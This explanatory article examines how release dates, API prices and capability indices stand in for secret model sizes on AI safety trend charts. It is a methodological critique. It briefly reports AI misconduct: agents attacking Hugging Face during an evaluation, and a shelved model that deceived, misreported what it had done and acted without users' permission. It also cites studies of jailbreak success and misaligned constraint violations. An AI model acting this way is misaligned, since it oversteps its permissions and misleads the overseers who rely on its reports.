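# Release date, price and capability scores as substitutes for model size in AI safety trends

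## Why are safety trends plotted against something other than model size?

Researchers who measure the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want to know whether larger models behave better or worse. But developers keep the sizes of the best-known commercial models secret, so outsiders can't check this directly. Charts of how safety changes "with scale" therefore often replace size with a model's release date, the price of using it, its combined score on a set of tests, or its rating in a public league table.

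A typical chart might plot twelve proprietary models (models that outsiders can use over the internet but cannot download) from four developers. The vertical axis shows a safety measure, such as the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, and the horizontal axis shows release dates from early 2024 to autumn 2026. The fitted line slopes upward, and the caption reads "safety improves with scale", although the chart doesn't show the size of any model. The chart may look much the same, and still omit model size, if the dates are replaced with scores on a capability index, a single number computed from a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

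Research papers commonly plot safety against something other than model size. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot, gave them harmful instructions such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and recorded how often each model's response violated medical ethics. They could plot that violation rate against release date for all 72 models. Their plot against size leaves out the 26 proprietary models and shows only the 46 open-weight ones, whose developers publish the model itself for download. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of safety risks in models that act as agents, plots safety scores against a measure of capability, each model's Elo rating on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

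### What "scale" means

Scale can mean the number of parameters in a model or the computation used to train it. Parameters are the stored numbers that training adjusts. In a "dense" model, all of them take part in producing every token (a word or piece of a word). Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes one such model, which learns to route each token to only a subset of its parameters, called "experts". A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters it uses for any one token.

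A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the models that Nakao and Takemoto tested, has 685 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. It is the largest open-weight model in their study by total count, but smaller than a dense 70-billion-parameter model by active count.

Whether to plot total or active parameters depends on what the other axis measures. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses total parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that total parameters predict better than active parameters how many obscure facts a mixture-of-experts model can recall. This is a reason to use total parameters when measuring knowledge, but it doesn't show that they are also the right count for refusal or deception.

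Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to estimate it as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Training the same network on a fifth of the data would take a fifth of the compute, with no change in parameter count. An author who reports an effect of scale therefore has to specify whether scale means parameter count or training compute.

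### What developers withhold

AI developers now disclose less about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but according to the survey, this probably understates real growth because the companies at the frontier stopped reporting.

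Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes model size. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) lists compute among the topics on which companies reveal least, and it records cases of companies disclosing less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported a training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

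Outsiders can estimate figures that developers will not publish, and researchers have tried to infer parameter counts from a model's answers. For training compute, Stanford HAI relies on the research group Epoch AI, which calculates it from the hardware and how long it ran, or counts operations from the architecture and training data. Where neither is possible, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark performance by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. This last method calls for some caution on a safety chart, because an axis labelled "estimated training compute" may include points that are really capability scores converted into FLOP.

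### Why researchers still want size on the axis

Developers choose a model's size before training it. If size itself changed how often models deceive or refuse, and by a known amount, safety researchers could estimate those rates for a larger model before it existed, and its developer could take them into account. Nakao and Takemoto explain that scaling laws already describe how capabilities improve predictably with model size and training compute, but they treat it as an open question whether safety-relevant behaviour follows similar trends.

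Researchers also need to know model size so they can control for it. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that when one model outperforms another and their sizes are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a better algorithm, better data or simply more parameters. Similarly, if a company's new model refuses more harmful requests than its old one, the company may have improved its safety training, enlarged the model, or both, and these explanations lead to quite different expectations about future models.

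### Three claims that one chart can carry

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, starts from the educational testing principle that a score is valid only for a particular interpretation and use. Likewise, a rising line on a trend chart can be good evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another, and authors often shift between three such claims.

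The most modest claim is that the two quantities move together. Researchers usually express this as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when high values of one quantity tend to go with high values of the other, and negative when they tend to go with low ones. A correlation describes the models on the chart, so adding a few models or dropping one developer may change it.

A stronger claim is that the trend line can be used to make useful predictions of how a model will do on a safety test nobody has run on it yet, given its release date or index score. The proper check is to make the prediction before running the test. Forecasting doesn't require a theory of why the line rises, but it works only if whatever made the line rise continues.

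The boldest claim is that size causes the change, meaning that a small model and a large one built with the same training recipe would differ in safety. The recipe consists of the data, the methods and the post-training, which is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text, including the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Any difference in safety between the two models is the effect of size under that recipe.

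Almost no chart of proprietary models comes close to isolating the effect of size, because developers change the training recipe with every release. They can also change the recipe without changing the size. *JFinBench* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further post-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, scores 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on the exams.

Post-training is the most obvious confounder. A confounder is a third factor that affects both plotted variables and so creates or hides a relation between them. Suppose that from 2024 to 2026 every developer built larger models and also put more work into safety training. Refusals would rise with size even if size had no effect on them. Publishing the parameter counts would not solve this problem, which is why Nakao and Takemoto, who had the counts for their open-weight models, also fitted a regression that includes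 release date and model family alongside size.

A little arithmetic shows how far a line drawn against time can be from an effect of size. Write *c* for the yearly rise in the refusal rate, which the chart gives. Write *b* for the change that a tenfold increase in parameters would cause, *g* for the yearly growth in size (in powers of ten), and *r* for the yearly change due to everything else, post-training included. If these influences simply add up, then

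*c* = *b* × *g* + *r*

Only *c*, the yearly change in the refusal rate, is visible. Suppose it is 8 percentage points and parameter counts triple each year, so *g* is about 0.48. If nothing but size has changed, *r* is zero and a tenfold larger model refuses about 17 points more. If post-training accounts for the whole rise, *r* is 8 and size has no effect. If post-training adds 12 points a year, a tenfold larger model refuses about 8 points less. The chart looks the same in all three cases. In reality *g* is secret too, so the one equation has three unknowns (*g*, *r* and the effect of size).

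The same line, plotted against a substitute for size, may still forecast well even if it gives no evidence about cause. As long as developers keep enlarging their models and improving their post-training at the same pace, next year's model will land near the line, whichever of the three histories is true. The forecast fails when a developer changes the balance between the two, for instance by training a model ten times larger with last year's safety training, which is the case where people want to know the effect of scale.

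### Four tests for a substitute

Release dates, prices, index scores and Elo ratings have different faults as substitutes for model size, some more serious than others. Four questions reveal these faults. Parameter count is the natural standard of comparison because it does well on nearly all four.

A good substitute for model size should stay the same as long as the model does. A parameter count does, but a price may not, because a developer can halve it without touching the model. If a substitute changes when the model hasn't, a point's position depends on the day someone looked it up, and even the plain correlation becomes hard to reproduce. To check whether a substitute is stable, researchers need to know that the model itself hasn't changed, so they use a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model. Nakao and Takemoto, for example, name "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" rather than just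 "GPT-4.1", since a developer may replace the model behind a product name. Even careful labelling has limits when a model runs on someone else's servers. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone repeating their runs would depend on endpoints and routing that outsiders cannot completely pin down.

A substitute for model size should at least rise with size within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way. If it doesn't separate the small models from the large ones, it doesn't measure size, even if it correlates closely with safety elsewhere. A substitute that passes this test can still rise with better data, longer training and heavier post-training as well as with size, so a higher value doesn't show which of these the developer changed.

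A substitute for model size may not mean the same thing for every developer. Two companies may reach the same benchmark score with models of very different sizes because one has better data or methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) allows for this in a regression that explains benchmark scores with separate terms for the period, the developer and the individual model. A safety chart that fits one line to every developer's models usually doesn't. It treats equal positions on the axis as equal sizes, and if they are not, differences between companies can affect the slope. Even parameter counts need care, because one developer may report the total for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while another reports the count for a dense model, which uses all of them.

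A substitute for model size can produce a misleading trend when the same behaviour affects both axes. A capability index that included a test of truthful answering would correlate with a measure of honesty largely because the two overlap. The overlap can also be less obvious. Li scores models on factual questions and cautions that, in heavily safety-tuned models, refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge. If refusal rate is plotted against that score, safety training moves a model up and to the left at the same time. The resulting slope would partly reflect how the two scores count refusals, and it would appear even among models of identical size.

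## What does a model's release date measure?

A model's release date is the day its developer made it available. It is the easiest substitute for size to obtain, because every public model has one, even if the developer discloses nothing else. But it isn't a property of the model itself. A chart of safety by release date compares models from different periods, and developers change many things besides size from one period to the next.

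### What changes along with the date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, see no inherent reason why a release date should affect a model's performance. They use it because they suspect it reflects both training compute and better algorithms, which do affect performance. They cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. Better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same compute, so a model's scores can rise without the model getting larger.

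Training data and post-training change too, and safety practice can change within weeks, independently of model size. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that it used new safety-training techniques and that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) significantly better than Sol. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

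Another change is the time that models spend reasoning. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, developers have increasingly trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. The effect is visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. (An earlier estimate of the recent rate was about 15.)

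The same model can also score differently depending on how long it is allowed to reason. In an older edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to about 32,000 reasoning tokens. At 14 points a year, that difference equals almost four months of progress, though the release date and parameter count are the same.

Test contamination also grows with time. If researchers publish a set of harmful requests in 2024, the training data for a 2026 model may include those requests and discussions of the right response. This could partly explain a high refusal rate on the test. Older models are less likely to have been trained on the test, so contamination can make refusal rates rise with release date even if newer models are no safer on requests that weren't in their training data.

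Safety measures taken from real use are also harder to interpret because users and their questions change along with the models. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates conversations from four countries and groups them by the model that served them. Safety has a weak but statistically significant association with release order in every country, and the association remains after accounting for country and topic. However, newer models served later conversations, so the study could not fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when the conversation took place.

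Forecasters can still use release dates as long as the changes between older and newer models keep advancing together. But release dates can't establish that size causes a trend, because they don't separate the effect of size from the effects of the other changes.

### Different models on the same date

OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on 7 August 2025. It has not published their sizes, but the names suggest that they differ. A chart that plots models by release date puts all three at the same horizontal position.

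Their capabilities are far apart. In the older edition of the ECI, Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150, GPT-5 mini at about 142 and GPT-5 nano at about 139, all at a medium reasoning setting. The gap of 10.8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano equals roughly nine months of progress at the frontier:

10.8 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.77 years ≈ 9 months

Epoch AI's September 2026 table has higher scores for the two smaller models, 145.9 for mini and 141.1 for nano, which reduces the gap to 8.9 points, or seven to eight months. The 90% confidence interval for nano allows a gap of six to eleven months. On any of these figures, models released on the same day can differ as much as flagship models released most of a year apart.

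Open-weight models show that models with the same release date can differ in size, among other things. Meta released Llama 3.1 in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on 23 July 2024. Their ECI scores are 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. The largest version has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, and the difference between their scores equals more than two years of progress at the slower rate that Epoch AI found for models without extended reasoning.

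A later model can also be much smaller. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, came out in April 2026 and scores 145.0. The largest Llama 3.1 model has more than eleven times as many total parameters but scores 16 points lower. Even the leading models may not have grown steadily in size, since some estimates suggest that they shrank for a time after GPT-4.

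### Why date and capability merge at the frontier

Many charts leave out small models and plot only the best model available at each time. This makes the trend look cleaner, but it also makes the effects of release date and capability almost impossible to separate.

Epoch AI fits its frontier line only to models that had the highest ECI score when they came out. There are 13 of them in the period of reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Because each model had to beat all the earlier ones, their order by date is the same as their order by score, and the rank correlation between date and capability is exactly 1. The same selection rule would give this correlation for any index.

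Any safety measure on such a chart therefore has the same rank correlation with date as with capability. If refusals rise with date, for example, they also rise with capability, and no statistical adjustment based on these ranks can show which of the two matters.

Adding smaller or weaker models from the same developer begins to separate the two. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for three groups of OpenAI models.

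| Release | Flagship | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5: 150.0 | GPT-5 mini: 145.9 | GPT-5 nano: 141.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4: 156.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini: 149.3 | GPT-5.4 Nano: 146.3 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 161.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra: 158.9 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 156.2 |

The ordinary correlation between release date and ECI score is above 0.99 for the three flagships alone and about 0.80 for all nine models. The fitted slope rises from about 12 points a year for the flagships to about 13 for all nine, because the weaker models in the table gained more than the flagships over the period.

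On a safety chart, the change can be much larger. Suppose a developer's flagship models refuse 80% of harmful requests in 2024, 85% in 2025 and 90% in 2026. The trend line rises by 5 points a year. Adding a small model from 2026 that refuses 70% makes the line fall by about half a point a year, although the flagships improved just as much. If the small model had come out in 2024 instead, the line would have risen more steeply.

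Researchers can therefore change the trend by choosing which models to include, and that choice should depend on the question. They can reasonably leave small models out of a chart of the most capable systems, but probably not out of a chart of the systems people use. Small models are the most informative points for separating date from capability. If models released together differ in safety, the difference must come from something other than release date, such as size, capability or post-training. With enough such models, researchers can also calculate a partial correlation, which measures how safety relates to one quantity after accounting for another.

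### Which date?

A developer finishes training a model, tests it, perhaps gives selected customers access, and then releases it more widely. A chart could show the date of any of these stages, but the developer usually publishes only the later dates.

GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its security and its alignment training. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI also slowed the release to add safety testing, after finding that the model's cybersecurity capabilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. On 3 September, OpenAI announced that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers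 and API developers to follow in the coming days.

A few days between limited and general access hardly matter on a chart that covers two years. A delay for safety work matters more because it can affect both axes. If a developer holds a model back for two months to improve its safety training, the model's point moves right and, if the training works, up. The slope then partly reflects the developer's caution. Plotting models by the date their main training run ended would avoid some of this, but outsiders seldom know that date.

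Even a careful source may give one model two release dates. Epoch AI's older table dates Grok-3 mini to 9 April 2025, while its September 2026 table gives 24 June. The older table lists the beta version, which may explain the difference. Eleven weeks corresponds to about 3 ECI points of frontier progress, so the same model could look ahead of the trend with the April date and behind it with the June date.

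A model's release date can also be ambiguous when a developer issues several snapshots under one name. Epoch AI lists three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, May and June 2025, with scores of 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and the March 2025 version scored 137.1. A safety researcher who tests the March version of DeepSeek-V3 but uses the original release date plots the result three months too early.

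A developer may update a model without announcing it or changing its name, so the published release date may be that of an earlier version. Two teams could test the "same" model six months apart, get different refusal rates and plot both at one date. Testing a fixed snapshot avoids this. If the developer doesn't offer one, the test date is the most reliable date available and should appear on the chart.

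### Models that never reach the chart

A plot of safety results against release date leaves out unreleased models, and a developer may withhold a model because of its safety results. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because the results being plotted help determine which models appear.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than OpenAI requires in its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission.

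A chart of deception by release date would therefore be missing a recent bad result. Suppose a developer trains four models in a row, with deception rates of 10%, 9%, 12% and 8%, and never releases a model that does worse than the last one it released. The public sees only 10%, 9% and 8%, a steady improvement. Under that rule, the published rates can never get worse on the developer's own test, whatever happens in training.

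News reports disagree on whether OpenAI has abandoned the model or postponed it. CNA describes the release as scrapped, whereas NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay and quotes Jain as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". If OpenAI retrains the model and releases it later, the chart will gain a point with a later date and presumably a better score, but it will still omit the version that failed.

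Despite this selection, a trend in released models can still predict how the next released model will behave, provided developers keep applying similar standards. But it is likely to overstate the safety of models that developers train and use internally before deciding whether to release them.

### How well does date predict?

Pimpale and colleagues compared release date with other predictors of capability. They split 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four consecutive groups by release date. As in real forecasting, they predicted each later group using a curve fitted only to the groups before it.

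Across all the models, release date was the worst of the four predictors. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 14.6 percentage points. The error was 10.2 points for training compute and 8.0 for the models' Elo ratings. The best predictor, with an error of 6.8 points, was a general capability score that Pimpale and colleagues computed from the other benchmarks.

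But date did better than compute in some forecasts of frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, on the compute axis, no model with less compute) had outscored. For these models, they also tried forecasting in two steps, first from date or compute to general capability and then from capability to the benchmark. The error was 8.2 points starting from date and 10.5 starting from compute. With Elo as the capability measure instead, the errors were 9.5 for date and 19.7 for compute. In one-step forecasts, compute was still slightly better, with an error of 11.9 compared with 12.5 for date.

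Release date can therefore be a good predictor of capability for frontier models but a poor one for models in general. We would expect this if small models come out at the same time as large ones and the frontier rule removes most of the small ones. The researchers point out that the evidence is still thin, because there are few frontier models and some of the test periods lasted only two months. They also predicted capabilities rather than safety, which may not change as smoothly over time.

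Nakao and Takemoto plotted violation rate against release date for the 72 models in their hospital-robot test. Newer models generally committed fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.612. The correlation was weaker within the proprietary models (−0.403) and within the open-weight models (−0.463).

Both groups improved over time, so the pooled trend probably doesn't come only from the difference between them. But the trend within each group is considerably weaker. A straight line fitted to the ranks accounts for about 37% of their variation across all the models, but only 16% across the proprietary ones (these shares are the squared rank correlations). Someone who used the pooled line to forecast a new proprietary model would be too confident.

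Violations fell consistently with release date for Claude and GPT models, but the trend was weaker or less regular for Gemini and Qwen models. The chart is good evidence that newer models in this sample did better on this test. It gives some support to a forecast for the next Claude or GPT model and less to one for the next Gemini. It gives no support to the claim that larger models are safer.

Comparisons between old and new versions give a more mixed result. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five cases and rose in four, with the largest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points). Developers evidently release some models that do worse than their predecessors on some outside tests, even if they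 withhold other models.

The trend looks better in computer code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) follows seven model families and finds that the newest models in every family write code that is both working and secure more often than the first ones did. Part of that gain comes from the code working more often. Google's models made the largest gain in security, but their gain in functionality was at least as large.

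Whether a later release appears safer can even depend on the form of the request. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares earlier and later releases from four model families, using text-only attacks and attacks that combine text with images. For the GPT models, the success rate of text-only attacks fell by 4% between the two releases, while that of combined attacks rose by 18%.

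## What does a model's API price measure?

A model's list price is what its developer charges per million tokens for use of the model through an API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. Developers usually charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which the customer sends. As a substitute for size, price has an advantage over release date because it usually separates a large model from a small one released on the same day. Price is also plausibly linked to size, because larger models take more computation to run. But a developer can change a model's price without changing its size, and the largest developers have done so.

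### What it costs to produce a token

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out what providers spend on running a model. In the simplest case, a single chip runs a dense model on short requests. For each token, the chip has to read all the parameters from its memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each one. It can also process several customers' requests together, as a batch, and then it reads the parameters only once for all of them. Reading and arithmetic happen at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the chip time per token:

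time per token = max( *p* × *N* / (*b* × *B*), 2 × *N* / *C* )

*N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, and *b* is the number of requests in the batch. The chip reads *B* bytes and does *C* operations per second. The only basis for treating price as a sign of size is that both terms are proportional to *N*, so a model twice as large takes twice as much chip time if nothing else changes.

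The other quantities matter just as much. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each and runs on a chip that reads 3.3 trillion bytes and does 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100). Reading the parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, a million tokens cost about $2.70 when the chip handles one request at a time and about one cent when it handles 300 at once. A provider with many customers can therefore run the same model far more cheaply than a provider with few. *Minions* (2025), a paper on dividing work between a user's device and the cloud, notes that for most models and hardware, arithmetic becomes the limit only at batches of more than 100.

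Speed also costs money, because a provider can deliver tokens faster by spreading the model over more chips, which then spend time waiting for each other, or by using smaller batches. Erdil found the provider Fireworks offering Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens. He estimates that API providers charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips, so most of the gap between 20 cents and the one-cent minimum seems to be the cost of speed rather than profit.

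For mixture-of-experts models, total size has only a weak effect on cost. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, while the amount of data read from memory depends on how many experts the whole batch uses. If each token uses one expert in sixteen, chosen at random, a single request reads about 6% of the experts, a batch of 10 reads about half, and a batch of 100 reads nearly all of them. In a large batch, however, that reading is shared among so many requests that each token accounts for very little of it.

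Total size matters more to a provider with few customers. DeepSeek V3.2 has about 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so by the same formula, it needs a batch about 18 times as large as a dense model's before arithmetic becomes the limit. A busy provider can fill such a batch. If price reflected only the cost of arithmetic, it would still track the active parameter count, and two models with very different total sizes could cost the same.

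### Estimating size from price and speed

In December 2024, Epoch AI published *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an attempt to infer model size from price and speed. It started from a reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also faster, at 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo.

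Erdil then calculated how quickly and cheaply a provider could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on rented chips. GPT-4o's price and speed fitted a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two, giving a range of 100 to 400 billion. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4o has the same proportions as GPT-4. If OpenAI built it with many more experts and used fewer of them per token, its total size could be much larger at the same price and speed.

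The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended even more on guesswork. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and delivered about 60 tokens per second. Erdil calculated that a very well optimised provider might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at that price and speed. He concluded that Sonnet was considerably smaller than GPT-4, at around 400 billion parameters, partly because he guessed that Anthropic charged a large markup.

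These estimates are now out of date. Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4, and the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Other researchers have since tried to infer size from the obscure facts a model can recall, which avoids the problem of markups.

If the estimates were roughly right, though, frontier models shrank by nearly a factor of ten between early 2023 and late 2024 while their capabilities rose. A chart that used capability in place of size would then have shown models growing over this period when they were shrinking. Erdil's main explanation is that demand for AI services grew so fast that the cost of running a model began to outweigh the cost of training it, and developers responded by training smaller models on more data. He thinks they also used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one.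 Price fell along with the estimated sizes, but this doesn't confirm that price tracks size, because Erdil inferred the sizes partly from the prices.

### When the price changes and the model doesn't

A better test of price is whether it changes when size stays the same. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the new price was for "the very same model".

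In a comment quoted by Willison (2025) the next day, Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied that the company had quantized o3: "Not quantized. Weights are the same." He added that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name. Quantizing o3 could have cut OpenAI's costs by storing the model's parameters less precisely, which lowers *p* in the formula.

Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance* reports that ARC Prize, an outside non-profit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, confirmed after the price cut that the performance of the snapshot o3-2025-04-16 hadn't changed. In ARC Prize's first results for o3, published in April, the model had solved 41% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025).

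OpenAI credited o3's 80% price cut to engineers who had made the model cheaper to run, but competition probably mattered too. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* points out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been much cheaper at similar performance, and Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025) puts Gemini's cost at a quarter of o3's. Neither explanation involves o3's size.

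An example with invented safety scores shows what such a cut does to a chart. Suppose that model A costs $4 per million output tokens and gives harmful answers to 10% of test questions, while o3 costs $40 and gives harmful answers to 20%. Charts usually show price on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. The slope is then

(20 − 10) ÷ log₁₀(40 ÷ 4) = 10 points per tenfold increase in price

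After the cut to $8, it is

(20 − 10) ÷ log₁₀(8 ÷ 4) ≈ 33 points per tenfold increase in price

Both models still give the same answers as before, but the forecast for a new model at $80 changes from 23% harmful answers on the first line to 53% on the second. If OpenAI had cut the price to $2, below model A's price, the slope would have become negative, and the chart would have shown the more expensive model as the safer one.

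A price can also rise because a model is more capable. In November 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, four times the price of Claude 3 Haiku. The company said the new model had beaten Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous flagship, on many benchmarks during final testing, so it had raised the price for Claude 3.5 Haiku "to reflect its increase in intelligence" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Claude 3.5 Haiku*).

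Anthropic hasn't said how large either Haiku model is, so part of the increase could reflect a larger model. But Anthropic said it raised the price because of the model's capability, and when a developer charges for capability, a price axis partly measures capability. About a month later, on 5 December, Anthropic lowered the price to $0.80 and $4.

Even at a single moment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had several prices. Anthropic's product page, *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, lists a standard price of $4 per million output tokens and a 50% discount for requests submitted in bulk. A version on Amazon's cloud service that runs 60% faster costs $5. The output price of one model therefore ranges from $2 to $5, depending on its speed and whether customers submit requests in bulk.

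A safety researcher who takes prices from an existing dataset may not notice such changes. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Haiku at $1.60 per million tokens, next to its October 2024 announcement date. That figure matches the average of the December input and output prices, with input weighted three to one. The same average at launch prices would be $2.00.

### Prices where sizes are known

Researchers can compare the prices of open-weight models with their published parameter counts. Four models from July 2024 in Epoch AI's dataset show that price tracks parameter count well within one developer's range but can track it poorly across developers. All four are dense, so their total and active parameter counts are the same.

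| Model | Developer | Parameters | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 8 billion | $0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 70 billion | $0.72 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 123 billion | $3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | $3.50 |

For the three Llama models, price rises almost in proportion to size. The 70-billion-parameter model is about nine times as large as the smallest one and costs seven times as much. The largest is nearly six times as large as the 70-billion-parameter model and costs about five times as much. Using this pattern to estimate the size of Mistral Large 2 from its price gives about 340 billion parameters, almost three times the true number. All four models came out within a day of each other, so falling prices over time don't explain the error.

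In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) looked at a larger and more recent part of the market. They collected data in the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a service that gives customers access to open-weight models hosted by many companies. They plotted list prices against total and active parameters for selected large models and found that price doesn't simply rise with total size. Active parameters are a better guide than total parameters to the computation per token, but models with similar active counts still had different prices.

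Hosting companies look at what others charge when setting prices. Most of the list prices that Li and colleagues compared were within 5% of the official price, even though speed varied much more between hosts. If hosts copy the official price, similar prices from a dozen companies are not independent measurements of what the model costs to run.

Li and colleagues calculated that about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B would have cost 7,355 yuan at the official price and 4,577 yuan when sent to cheaper hosts, a saving of 38%. The model nominally had 32 billion parameters in both cases. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that customers save money by switching hosts, and they disclose this conflict. The conflict is more relevant to the estimated savings than to the finding that price doesn't correspond to size.

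Cheap hosting can also distort charts of safety against price. Li and colleagues warn that a host may quantize a model, fine-tune it or add safety layers, and still offer it under the original name. A researcher who tests the model through such a host could find a different refusal rate as well as a different price. These differences could create a relation between price and safety among copies of what is nominally one model.

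### Why a price means different things in different years

The price of a given level of capability has fallen quickly, which is a further problem for charts that cover several years. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it cost $37.50 per million tokens by Epoch AI's average and answered 33% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost $0.12. Epoch AI calculates that the price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across other tests and levels of performance, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900.

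Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower but still rapid decline. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they regressed the cost of running a whole benchmark on the model's score and the date. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, in which they include better training data and distillation, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

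At the same time, the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. So a customer who paid $10 per million tokens in both 2023 and 2025 got very different models, and whether a price is cheap or expensive depends on the year.

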